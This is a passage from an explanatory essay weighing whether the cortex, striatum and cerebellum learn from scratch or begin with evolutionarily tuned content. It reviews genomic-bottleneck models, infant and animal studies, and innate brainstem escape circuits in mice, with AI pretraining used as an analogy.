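More recent work focuses on repeated structure. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on memory tasks, such as reporting whether the last few digits in a stream of ones and zeros contain an odd or even number of ones. They trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons on the easiest version, then added copies of it for harder versions. The copies kept the original's internal wiring, but the connections from each module to the next still had to be found. With 80-neuron modules, training those connections directly adds 6,400 weights per link. A generator with three layers of 16 units could produce all of these weights, and its size hardly had to increase as the task got harder. With small modules, the generated networks were also more robust to random damage to the links.

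This is relevant to the cortex because neuroscientists have long suspected that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit. The experiment shows that wiring can be inherited efficiently, but it doesn't show a skill that works before learning, because each of these networks still had to train its output connections for every version of the task.

### Too small, or closed to what parents learn?

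Shuvaev and colleagues admit that one step of their method is biologically unrealistic. After the large network learns, its learned weights change the generator. In an animal, this would mean that what a parent learned changed the genes it passed on, as Lamarck believed. They answer that natural selection can produce a similar result more slowly, through the Baldwin effect. If learning a behaviour quickly is an advantage, selection favours genes that speed up the learning, until the behaviour hardly needs to be learned.

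The size of the genome may not be the real constraint. Genome size varies enormously between species. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, so the human genome could have been much larger. Much of the human genome also appears to be junk, so it seems to have room for more knowledge if passing that on were a large advantage.

Spare room in the genome may not be usable, though, because useful DNA, unlike junk, needs maintenance. Mutations damage it, and selection has to remove the damage. Suppose each individual leaves four offspring (crediting half of each child to each parent) and one of the four survives to breed. Selection then provides at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per generation for correcting errors across the entire genome. This rough argument implies a limit on how much genetic information a species can maintain, however long its DNA. All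 the genes share this small supply of selection, so a species couldn't maintain an unlimited number of them even if each brought enough benefit to outweigh the mutations it suffers.

Learned skills are also not inherited genetically, and a larger genome would not remove this separate limit. Someone who spends ten years learning to shape flint has the same genes to pass on at the end as at the beginning. Evolution can encode a skill only by selecting among random mutations over many generations, and those mutations affect behaviour indirectly, by changing how the brain grows. Evolution had plenty of time to do this for walking, which young deer need in much the same form in every generation, but it had no such chance with arithmetic or the layout of a particular forest.

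This second limit seems more important in explaining why people have to learn so much, and it gives a better idea of what evolution might have put into the cortex. That could still include features of the world that have stayed the same for millions of years, such as edges and solid objects, since neither the size of the genome nor the barrier rules them out. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* predicts that animals under stronger genomic constraints should change more with experience after birth. Testing this would require a measure of how much usable information a genome contains, and genome length is a poor measure, as the lungfish shows.

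### The squirrel and the zebra

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, started a public argument about what animals inherit. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that large language models start in the wrong place because they imitate people. He said that infants wave their hands, move their eyes and see what happens, without anyone showing them the correct muscle movements, and that squirrels don't go to school. If researchers understood a squirrel, he said, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. His argument is about how animals learn, and it doesn't require that they start with nothing.

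In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an early OpenAI researcher, replied that the squirrel is a misleading model because an animal's DNA encodes a powerful initial setting for the billions of parameters in its brain. He gives the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner with random weights would. In his view, much of what people call learning is maturation, and most of the rest is fine-tuning of something that already works.

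Karpathy also argues that setting billions of parameters takes a lot of information, and that occasional rewards provide little. Evolution supplied this information for animals. Language models get it from pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Sutton had already partly answered this argument in his interview, where he said that an animal learns from everything it senses, not only from reward, and that its model of what leads to what comes mostly from those sensations. A newborn brain may therefore have more information to learn from than Karpathy allows, though it would still need time to use it, and a newborn zebra has only minutes to do so.

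In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October episode of the same podcast, Karpathy repeated that evolution encodes the weights in DNA and added that he had no idea how. Patel objected that the genome has no room for every synapse. (He put the genome's size at three gigabytes, which is about four times too high at two bits per base.) Evolution seemed to him more like a search for the learning algorithm. Karpathy largely agreed. He said that the weights are obviously not stored as such, that there must be some dramatic compression, and that the genome also encodes learning algorithms that take over later.

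The remaining position is stronger than his original one because it no longer conflicts with the arithmetic. Selection has acted on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years and rewards a good start, and Shuvaev and colleagues have shown that a small generator can provide one. On this view, evolution is unlikely to have left the largest part of the human brain to start with useless weights.

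### Two pathways or one

Byrnes accepts that the zebra inherits its ability to run, but denies that we can infer anything about its cortex from this. A mouse, for instance, flees when a dark shape expands overhead, which is often a diving bird. In his account, a detector in the brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex receives the same scene along a separate route and has to learn from it, so the animal can be competent from the start even though its cortex is not. On the pretraining view, by contrast, a single pathway through the cortex starts out tuned and experience refines it.

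He therefore compares evolution to a programmer who searches for good architectures, hyperparameters and reward functions, rather than to a first round of training. The genome could encode these compactly. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in *Asterisk*, describes a similar proposal its author made in 2016, that evolution may have built many specific cost functions (rules that score how badly a network is doing) to train different parts of the cortex in what the animal needs to know.

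Byrnes's reply works well against the usual examples. Spiders have no cortex, so their webs are not evidence of what a cortex inherits. The zebra and the colt do have one, but we cannot tell from watching them run whether they are using it. The reply is weaker against Zador's argument from selection. Evolution could still give the cortex a head start when the brainstem has an innate escape circuit, and even a slightly useful cortex should be better than a useless one. Byrnes needs to explain why evolution would not have produced this advantage. It may have been small if the brainstem already handled whatever was urgent, and the digit network's trouble learning to recognise clothes shows that a tuned start can interfere with later learning. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that their own model of selection does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. None of this is decisive,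 because evolution could have tuned only the parts that would stay useful.

As a control in their digit experiment, they shuffled the generated weights, which kept the overall mix of strengths but destroyed the pattern. Accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, yet the shuffled network still learned markedly faster than an ordinary random one. Its weights helped it learn but contained no knowledge of digits. Byrnes expects an untrained cortex to resemble the shuffled network, while evolutionary pretraining implies that it should resemble the unshuffled one.

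| Test on a cortex that has not yet learned | Evolutionary pretraining | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Use its output to guide behaviour | Better than chance at some useful task | No better than chance |
| Shuffle synapses locally, keeping the broad wiring plan | Innate skills suffer | Nothing useful is lost |
| Remove it | Some innate behaviour disappears | Innate behaviour survives |

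Orderly wiring would not show whether the cortex learns from scratch, because the genome could specify an elaborate wiring plan in either case. Orderly activity, of the kind researchers have recorded in very young cortex, would count against learning from scratch only if it already helped the animal do something and had not come from earlier learning.

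## Whether the cortex begins without useful content

Byrnes's reply about the zebra works only if the parts of the brain that he thinks learn from scratch do start out useless. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* lists three such parts. The first is the whole cortex, which he defines broadly enough to include the hippocampus. The second is the "extended striatum", a group of structures that seem to grow from the same embryonic tissue, including the striatum proper, the nucleus accumbens and the lateral septum. The third is the cerebellum. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem do not learn from scratch, and neither do a few smaller structures such as the pineal gland.

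The figure was 96% when he first published the series in 2022. He had counted the entire telencephalon, the part of the embryonic brain that grows into the two hemispheres, but in July 2024 he decided this was too broad. The telencephalon also contains the pallidum, parts of which he now thinks are basically an extension of a brainstem system. He also removed the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, because it does more than help the cortex learn. He expects a few more small exceptions. These changes did not reclassify any part of the cortex, so they have little effect on his argument.

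Most of his argument is about the cortex, and his evidence for the striatum is thin. He points out that one type of neuron seems to occur throughout the striatum, which suggests a single learning algorithm, and he believes he was the first to write the phrase "striatal uniformity".

### What moves a newborn

Some of the best-known evidence against an empty cortex comes from babies. Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists hold that infants have "core knowledge", a small set of innate systems for thinking about objects, places, number and other people. In one experiment, Véronique Izard, Spelke and their colleagues played streams of syllables to newborns who were two days old on average. Each syllable was repeated a fixed number of times, such as 4 or 12. The babies then looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. If the cortex recognised that match, it was already useful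 at that age.

Byrnes would first ask whether any such result is real. Two respected books on child development report as fact that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but researchers have argued about this for decades, and newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. He would then ask whether the baby learned the behaviour, since a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn from. Finally, he would ask which part of the brain produced it.

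*Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, by the psychologists Blumberg and Adolph (2023), strongly supports him on the last of these. Researchers infer what babies know from movements of the eyes, head and limbs, and Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex controls none of these movements at birth. A rat's motor cortex connects to its spinal cord within days of birth, but at 25 days, electrically stimulating the motor cortex still produces only the simplest movements, such as extending the wrist. Complex movements like grasping appear a few days later. Kittens, which are born nearly as mature as human babies, show the same delay. Before they are 60 days old, stimulation produces movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67%, the adult level, at 81 to 90 days.

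Humans seem to follow the same order more slowly. Blumberg and Adolph cite a single model that accurately predicts the timing of 271 developmental events in 18 species of mammal, and put the beginning of cortical control in humans at three to six months. Researchers can't stimulate a healthy baby's brain with electrodes, but strokes provide a natural experiment. A stroke in the cortex often paralyses an adult at once, whereas a similar stroke around birth typically causes no detectable motor disability for at least six months.

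The brainstem can produce movement much sooner than the cortex. In two-day-old kittens, stimulating the superior colliculus moves the eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears. In week-old rats, neurons in the red nucleus, another brainstem structure, fire just before the forelimb moves, and stimulating these neurons moves the limb.

Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, reply that adults' thinking also depends on loops between the cortex and lower structures, so a movement that starts in the brainstem can still express thought. They note that brain scans of infants under six months show all the major cortical networks in roughly the adult arrangement. They suggest that the cortex influences behaviour weakly from the beginning and gradually more strongly, but admit that this view, like the rival one, goes well beyond the data. In *Infant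 action and cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph answer that the dispute is partly about whether infants and adults share the same representations of matters such as number and morality.

Liu and colleagues' proposal would be a problem for Byrnes if the early influence were both useful and unlearned. But one of their own examples helps him, because thinking about number activates subcortical regions as well as the cortex in adults. He could therefore argue that something below the cortex lets the newborns match sounds to shapes.

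The delay in motor control is more useful for defending learning from scratch than for confirming it. A cortex that cannot control movement cannot do anything useful, whatever its weights are, so evolution could have given it good weights and still delayed its control of movement until four months. But the delay would still need a reason. *More Than a Small Brain* suggests that different structures start to produce movement at very different ages because immature motor structures could interfere with behaviour that already works. That explanation makes most sense if the cortex's early commands would be bad ones.

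The motor cortex begins as a sensory area. According to Blumberg and Adolph, the brainstem of an eight-day-old rat produces hundreds of thousands of small twitches of the limbs and whiskers every day during sleep, and each twitch sends a signal back to the cortex. Dooley and Blumberg (2018), in *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement*, recorded from rats of about this age and found that cells in the forelimb area responded overwhelmingly to these twitches and not to movements the rat made while awake. By day 12 they responded to both. The resulting sensory map of the body lines up with the motor map that develops later. It looks very much as if the brainstem is providing practice data to a cortex that has to learn about the body it will control.

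### One algorithm with many jobs

The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, yet its structure is similar nearly everywhere. According to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, every part runs more or less the same algorithm. Byrnes strongly believes this, with caveats. Most of the cortex has six layers but some has only three, neuron shapes differ between regions, and one map distinguishes 180 areas. He regards these as differences in hyperparameters and wiring. Three-layered cortex also shades gradually into six-layered cortex. He argues that if the two ran unrelated algorithms, some of the tissue in between would have no working algorithm.

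Byrnes thinks anyone who accepts cortical uniformity should also accept learning from scratch, because he can't see how the first could work without the second. If every area of the cortex runs the same algorithm, the differences in what the areas do must come from their inputs and training signals. Similarly, the transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements depending on its training.

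The genome could still give each area of the cortex different starting weights for the same algorithm, much as two trained transformers can have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. The activity of many genes varies across the cortex, so its neurons could carry labels like those that Shuvaev and colleagues' generator used. The cortex's uniformity makes learning from scratch the simpler explanation, but it does not rule out innate differences in weights.

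A more direct test is to give an area the wrong input. In the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which feeds the auditory cortex. When the animals grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and formed a similar though less orderly map. Later, the team rewired only one hemisphere and used the normal one to train the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light then appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

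Pinker discusses the ferret experiments in chapter 5 of *The Blank Slate*, where he answers people who use neural plasticity to revive that doctrine. He suggests that the early stages of hearing and vision involve similar problems, so the two areas may have had similar circuits to begin with. This is a fair limit on what the experiments show. Defenders of evolutionary pretraining can also reply that a network that starts with weights for one task can be retrained on another. The results do make it hard to believe that the auditory cortex contains innate knowledge about sound that resists change, but they don't show that it contained nothing. Showing that would require evidence that the rewired area learned as fast as an area with no preset weights. The disorder in the rewired area's map doesn't settle the question, because it could come from preset weights suited to sound or only from wiring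 suited to sound.

In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex takes on functions even further from vision. It becomes active when they read Braille, and magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt it cause them to make mistakes. The same pulses don't cause mistakes in sighted people reading raised letters by touch. One skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, lost the ability to read it after strokes in both occipital lobes, where the visual cortex lies. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex also respond to the grammar and meaning of spoken sentences, although no one supposes that evolution gave it starting weights for grammar.

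The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis draw a different conclusion from blindness in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), a defence of innate concepts and innate systems for particular subjects. They stress that the reorganisation is limited, because areas that specialise in certain categories in sighted people often specialise in the same categories in people who have never seen, using touch or sound instead. For instance, the area that responds to pictures of faces in sighted people responds to models of faces that blind people explore with their hands. Laurence and Margolis take this to suggest that the area's subject matter is innate.

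The stability of these areas could also result from innate wiring. An area with strong built-in connections to regions that handle social behaviour may learn about faces from whichever sense provides information on them. The stability is therefore compatible with both views. The use of visual cortex for language is harder to explain on a strong version of the innate-content view, though on weaker versions it could be retraining.

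### Random mixing in the cerebellum

Byrnes also argues from pattern separation, in which the brain mixes its inputs at random before learning from them. This mixing would explain why evolution could not install useful weights even if they were an advantage.

The berry network described earlier shows what this is good for. Suppose there are now two species of berry. One is sweet when red and soft, and the other is sweet when green and firm. Red firm berries and green soft ones are both bitter. Redness and softness are each 1 or 0, and the network, which now has an added constant b, should give a positive number for sweet berries and a negative one for bitter berries:

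output = b + (w₁ × redness) + (w₂ × softness)

For the two sweet kinds, b + w₁ + w₂ and b must both be above zero, so their sum, 2b + w₁ + w₂, must be too. For the two bitter kinds, b + w₁ and b + w₂ must both be below zero, so their sum, which is also 2b + w₁ + w₂, must be below zero. No weights can satisfy both conditions, however long the network trains.

We can now add a large layer of extra cells in front of it. Each one adds up a random selection of inputs and fires if the total passes a random threshold. Most are useless for the task, but by luck one fires only when a berry is both red and soft. With b = 1, w₁ = −2, w₂ = −2 and a weight of 4 on this cell, the output is +1 for both sweet kinds and −1 for both bitter kinds. Learning only had to change the last set of weights. Byrnes thinks this suits brains because neurons can easily adjust a single layer of connections from an error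 signal, whereas sending errors back through several layers is complicated at best.

The cell that happens to be useful would be in a different place in another animal. The genome can't set the weight on that cell in advance, because which cell it will be isn't determined until after the genome is formed. Any circuit that takes input from a randomly mixed layer therefore has to learn from scratch, even if natural selection strongly favoured starting with useful content.

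Is the mixing really random? The brain seems to use tiny neurons called granule cells for it, and the cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Each typically takes about four inputs. If a cell chose its four from 50 nearby fibres, there would be 230,300 possible choices, or about 18 bits' worth:

5 × 10¹⁰ cells × 18 bits = 9 × 10¹¹ bits

That is 150 times as much information as the human genome can hold, which makes randomness plausible, although a compact rule could still fix all the choices. Byrnes also cites fruit flies, which have a structure that works in a similar way. Its connections differ even between flies with identical genes.

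The argument is strongest for the cerebellum and the hippocampus, which also has a layer of granule cells. Byrnes extends it to the cortex, where many areas receive their input through granule cells in the fourth layer. The neuroscientifically informed critic who questioned him about when a brain starts accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex. Neighbouring granule cells in the cortex usually receive similar signals, because the cortex contains orderly maps of the body and the senses. Even if each cell's exact connections were random, evolution could arrange the next layer to suit what the neighbourhood as a whole represents. The critic added that connections from the fourth layer to the layers above are not random.

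Byrnes claims randomness only at the small scale, which is compatible with a coarse innate map. But his conclusion requires that the next layer's input have no dependable structure, and a coarse map provides some. Pattern separation therefore limits what evolution could install in the cortex but does not prevent it from installing anything.

### Edges before sight

The same critic's most serious objection is based on animals that have never seen anything. Cells in the primary visual cortex resemble the trained filter described earlier, since each responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found such cells in young kittens and monkeys with no visual experience. The critic points out that if experimenters sew an animal's eyelids shut before it first sees, it still has these cells, an orderly map of the retina, and separate territories for the two eyes.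 Once its eyes open, it can already find its way around fairly well.

Preset weights would explain this directly. Byrnes explains it with retinal waves instead. Before the eyes open, neighbouring cells in the retina fire together in patches that sweep across it, without any light. The front of each wave is a moving edge, so the cortex could learn from the waves as it would from pictures. In 2008, Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field gave simulated waves to an algorithm that looks for efficient ways to describe its input. It learned edge detectors much like those it learns from photographs of natural scenes.

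Byrnes asked his critic whether the cells would still prefer certain angles in an animal that had never had retinal waves. The critic replied that blocking the waves damages the cortex about as much as having no eyes would. The critic also described mutant mice whose waves still occur but have a weaker pattern in space and time. These mice have disrupted visual responses and fail to follow moving stripes. They are stronger evidence than the blocking experiments, because blocking the waves might do damage just by depriving neurons of activity they need to stay healthy. If the pattern of the activity also matters, the cortex is probably extracting something from it.

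On this evidence, orientation-selective cells do not refute learning from scratch, though someone who believes in evolutionary pretraining might say that they meant training on pictures arranged by the genome. The remaining dispute is whether the cortex has *any* useful weights without such training.

The twitches of sleeping rats suggest a way to test whether the cortex begins with useful content. A rat's motor cortex first produces movements at about 25 days of age. If a researcher could scramble the feedback from every twitch until then without harming the cortex, evolutionary pretraining would predict that its first commands would still be better than random, while learning from scratch would predict that they would be no better.

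### Faces, scenes and supermarket shelves

Edges are simple and common in retinal waves, but faces don't appear in them. Face patches are therefore a better place to look for innate content. These are areas of cortex in adult monkeys and humans that respond much more to faces than to anything else.

Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues raised a few macaques that never saw a face. The staff who hand-reared the animals wore welding masks. Scans showed that these monkeys had no face patches in the usual places, although they did have patches for hands, which they had seen constantly. They also tended to look at hands in pictures where normally raised monkeys look at faces. Arcaro and Livingstone separately scanned newborn macaques and found that the visual system already had an orderly layout, in which neighbouring parts of cortex corresponded to neighbouring parts of the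 visual field. This layout extended into the areas where face patches later form. They proposed that face patches develop within it because monkeys look straight at faces, so the region for central vision sees faces repeatedly.

Together, these two results are some of Byrnes's best evidence. The layout at birth is a wiring plan, and the selectivity for faces comes from experience. A monkey with useful innate weights for faces should have had at least a weak face patch. However, deprivation may have destroyed an innate patch rather than prevented a learned one. An earlier behavioural result also conflicts with this evidence, because Yoichi Sugita found that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred them to other objects when they first saw them. Byrnes can attribute that preference to the brainstem, as he does with human newborns' tendency to turn towards faces.

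Two groups have recently scanned awake babies, which is difficult because the babies have to lie still and stay interested. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, showed pictures to 130 two-month-olds and got usable data from 101. They also had data from 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. The pictures came from 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts, with three pictures per category. The researchers measured the pattern of brain activity each picture produced and calculated which pictures produced similar patterns. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match.

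| Measure | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with adults in early visual cortex | 0.79 | 0.79 | – |
| Match with adults in the ventral visual cortex, which recognises objects | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |
| Grouping into living and non-living things (ventral) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Consistency between groups of participants in a lateral object area | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The researchers still found separate living and non-living groups after controlling for size, colour and two measures of shape. The ventral cortex was therefore far from random at two months, although babies don't distinguish these groups in their looking behaviour until about ten months. The lateral area, which also handles objects in adults, showed no reliable structure at two months.

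The researchers also compared the babies' brain activity with an artificial network. The two matched better after the network was trained on images than before. The match was similar whether the network had learned from labelled pictures or from unlabelled ones, which are closer to what a baby gets. Byrnes would expect this if two months is long enough to learn. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience explains everything, because two-month-olds have blurry sight and poor colour vision. They suggest that evolution may have adapted the cortex to separate categories, but leave the question open. Two of their categories were shopping carts and supermarket shelves. Evolution cannot have prepared the cortex for either, so the features that separated them must have been learned or be general enough to tell almost any pictures apart.

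Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, studied three cortical areas that respond to places such as rooms and streets. They scanned 32 infants aged two to nine months while they watched videos of scenes, objects and faces. All three areas responded more to scenes, including in the 22 infants who couldn't yet crawl. Learning to see places therefore does not depend on moving through them on one's own. The effect is small, and it was statistically significant only in tests that first located the likely area in each baby, not in a search of the whole brain after statistical correction.

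To estimate how much babies have seen, Kamps and colleagues texted 222 parents and other caregivers at random times to ask whether the child had just been in motion and which way it was facing. The younger half of the scanned infants averaged 3.7 months. By that age, a typical baby has spent about 147 waking hours being carried or pushed while facing forward. That could be enough experience to learn from. The paper cites a network that trained on 200 hours of video from one child's head camera and reached 70% of the accuracy of a standard network trained on a huge set of photographs. However, that child was older and could see better than a three-month-old.

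If the scene areas learn gradually, their preference for scenes should grow with age. Kamps and colleagues found no reliable growth between two and nine months, which is slight evidence against learning, but they warn that measurements from individual babies are noisy. They conclude that their results fit either a preference that needs a few weeks of passive looking or one that needs almost no visual experience.

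So neither study shows which view is right. Both imply that if these areas learn from scratch, they reach a recognisable form within two to four months. Scans of babies in their first days would be much more informative.

### Neurons without a body

A brain organoid is a ball of brain tissue, a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells. It has no eyes, ears or limbs, so it cannot have learned anything about the world. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (2025), Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded neurons firing in slices of human organoids placed on chips with 26,400 recording sites. Activity came in bursts of a few hundred milliseconds, separated by several seconds of relative quiet. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these neurons tended to reach their peak firing rates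 in the same order each time. The order disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data while keeping each neuron's average firing rate the same.

Van der Molen and colleagues found similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cultures where mouse cortical neurons had been separated and reconnected on a flat surface. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how the tissue grows in three dimensions. The team concludes that a "preconfigured architecture" produces them, rather than experience.

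UC Santa Cruz, which led the work, went further in a press release titled *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world* (2025). The experiment does not support that claim. A network with random weights can also produce a repeating sequence if its units feed back into one another, and no one could say what a sequence in an organoid represents or what it would help an animal do. Byrnes already believes in an innate architecture, so he can accept everything the experiment found.

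*Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* (2026) supports this reading. Organoids resembling two different parts of the mouse forebrain developed differently organised networks without outside input, and the difference correlated with how many inhibitory neurons of a certain type they contained. The mix of cells is a clear case of architecture. In an older example from Pinker's chapter, mice that lack a gene for releasing chemical messengers, and so have silent synapses, still have a normal-looking brain at birth, with layers, pathways and synapses in place. This counts against the view that activity builds the brain, but it doesn't show whether the silent synapses had useful strengths.

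One finding that van der Molen and colleagues cite is more of a challenge because it involves real animals and a recognisable task. In the third week after birth, the mouse hippocampus produces firing sequences that resemble those it later produces when the animal runs along a track, and more experience in that week does not improve them. The hippocampus may have an innate model of moving through space, or it may equally have a stock of ready-made, meaningless sequences to which the animal attaches places as it explores. In the second case, the sequences would be much like the randomly mixed cells in the cerebellum, which are available from the beginning but useful only after something has learned what they stand for.

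### Who holds which view

Few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so it is hard to say what most of them think. A veteran of the field told Byrnes that everyone enjoyed arguing about nature and nurture in the 1990s and then got sick of it. When Byrnes asked for an up-to-date review of the evidence, he got a recommendation for a 25-year-old book.

Byrnes's own rough survey suggests that many neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, who explain thinking by networks of simple units, agree with him. One of them, Randall O'Reilly, has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes thinks Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build theories of the cortex with AI in mind, would mostly agree. The closest view to his own that he has found is in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms divide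 the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" parts in nearly the same way he does.

Evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Pinker, disagree with Byrnes. They see the mind as a collection of specialised systems that evolved for particular problems. He also lists Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as probabilistic programs. Tenenbaum and his colleagues argue that children begin with "start-up software" for physics and for other people's minds, and that machines will need something similar. But they allow that infants might learn some of this very early, so their position is closer to Byrnes's than it sounds. Byrnes puts Zador in a third group, which discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in this respect.

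Byrnes is "quite confident" of his hypothesis, mainly because of his experience using it rather than the studies of newborns, uniformity and pattern separation. For years he has assumed that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum get all their useful content from learning, and has tried to explain facts about psychology and the brain on that basis. He expected to reach a dead end quickly if the assumption was wrong, but says he keeps finding good explanations. Other people can't evaluate that experience as they would a brain scan, but they can examine the explanations. Each one needs a source for whatever the cortex learns to do, and for much of a young animal's behaviour that source has to be the small part of the brain that works from the start.

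## Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Byrnes divides the brain into a steering subsystem, which works from the start, and a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He compares it to what programmers call "business logic", code that spells out particular requirements case by case. For example, a payroll program might pay double for work on a public holiday, except to salaried staff, who get a day off instead. A programmer has to write that rule in explicitly because it doesn't follow from any general principle. An animal's genome needs many rules like this, for when to shiver, sneeze, flee or mate.

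Even one such rule can be complicated. Chen and Macosko (2026) give the example of swallowing in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. A circuit in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, contracts dozens of muscles in the head in a precise order. It also has to coordinate with breathing, so that food doesn't go down the windpipe, and adjust to what is already in the mouth and stomach. They think the steering subsystem stores hundreds of patterns like this one.

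When an animal eats, nerves from the tongue carry taste signals to the medulla, and hormones in the blood carry information about the body's fat stores to the hypothalamus. Innate rules combine these signals. Some of the output goes straight to the body and makes the animal salivate, release digestive juices and swallow. The rest goes to the learning subsystem as training signals, partly through dopamine, and makes the animal more likely to return to where it found the food. The bodily reactions don't need the cortex. Byrnes thinks this independence suits anything an animal must do from birth or must never get wrong.

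Experiments on animals without a cortex suggest how much the rest of the brain can do. In 1981, Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sandra Hamilton described hamsters that had lost their neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex, at birth. These hamsters developed and behaved normally. But hamsters whose damage also reached the cortex along the midline and the hippocampus beneath it never learned to play, and the females were poor mothers. Byrnes would predict the main result, but the exception is awkward for him because he thinks both of these additional areas learn from scratch. He could answer that play and mothering depend partly on learning, or that the damage cut fibres running to the hypothalamus.

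### Why fixed reactions need their own senses

Byrnes thinks a mouse needs its separate visual routes to the brainstem and the cortex because the genome couldn't make the mouse flee from hawks by wiring its visual cortex to an escape circuit. The visual cortex learns whatever patterns it encounters, which may or may not include a dark blob expanding overhead. If it does learn that pattern, the cells that represent it will differ from one mouse to the next, so the genome can't specify a connection from those cells to the escape circuit. The circuit needs input from a detector whose position and meaning the genome can fix in advance. Byrnes places this detector in the superior colliculus, which also directs the eyes.

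Byrnes finds that other senses, like vision, feed two systems in the brain. Taste signals go to an area of the cortex and to a nucleus in the medulla, and smells reach the steering subsystem by a separate, obscure route. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats the brain's two visual systems as a leading example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes disagrees and says he would also build two sensory systems into an AGI.

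### The looming shadow

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, studied what makes mice flee by putting them one at a time in a box with a monitor for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. When a mouse reached the middle of the box, a black disc appeared directly above it. The disc grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the visual field in a quarter of a second (a fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees) and stayed that size for another quarter of a second, and then the sequence repeated. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three began running within 250 milliseconds, before the disc reached full size. Mice reacted this way the first time they saw the disc.

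No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that grew or shrank, or from a disc that darkened without growing. A black disc on a monitor under the floor caused no escapes at all. Yilmaz and Meister also varied the speed of expansion from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second, and only 35 degrees per second made mice flee within a second. To make mice flee quickly, the disc therefore has to be dark, overhead and growing at about the right speed, which is the sort of arbitrary list that business logic contains.

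A mouse's response also depends on where the disc appears and how it moves. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled from a disc overhead in 42 of 56 trials (75%), typically after 0.45 seconds. When the disc was on a monitor to the side, they fled in 36 of 68 trials (53%), typically after 1.79 seconds. *Vision Guides Selection of Freeze or Flight Defense Strategies in Mice* (2016) reports that a small disc sweeping across the ceiling without growing tends to make mice freeze. Freezing makes sense if the disc resembles a distant bird that has not yet seen the mouse.

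The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that stimulating the colliculus makes rodents behave defensively, and that damaging it weakens their reactions to an approaching threat. The colliculus contains a map of the visual field, and the genome seems to link different parts of the map to different reactions. *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms* describes how stimulating the part for the upper field makes a rodent freeze or flee, while stimulating the part for the lower field makes it explore. This arrangement suits an animal that finds food on the ground and whose predators attack from above. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, found that two groups of collicular neurons feed separate pathways, one for escape and one for freezing.

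Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, worked out how the mouse decides whether to run. Neurons deep in the colliculus were more active when the threat was stronger. They connect to the periaqueductal gray, a region near the centre of the midbrain, where the neurons' activity reflected only the choice to escape and how vigorously the mouse ran. The connection between the two is weak and unreliable, but the mouse can't escape without it. Evans and colleagues suggest that the weakness is useful, because only strong and sustained activity in the colliculus can get through. The circuit in effect computes:

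run if threat level > threshold

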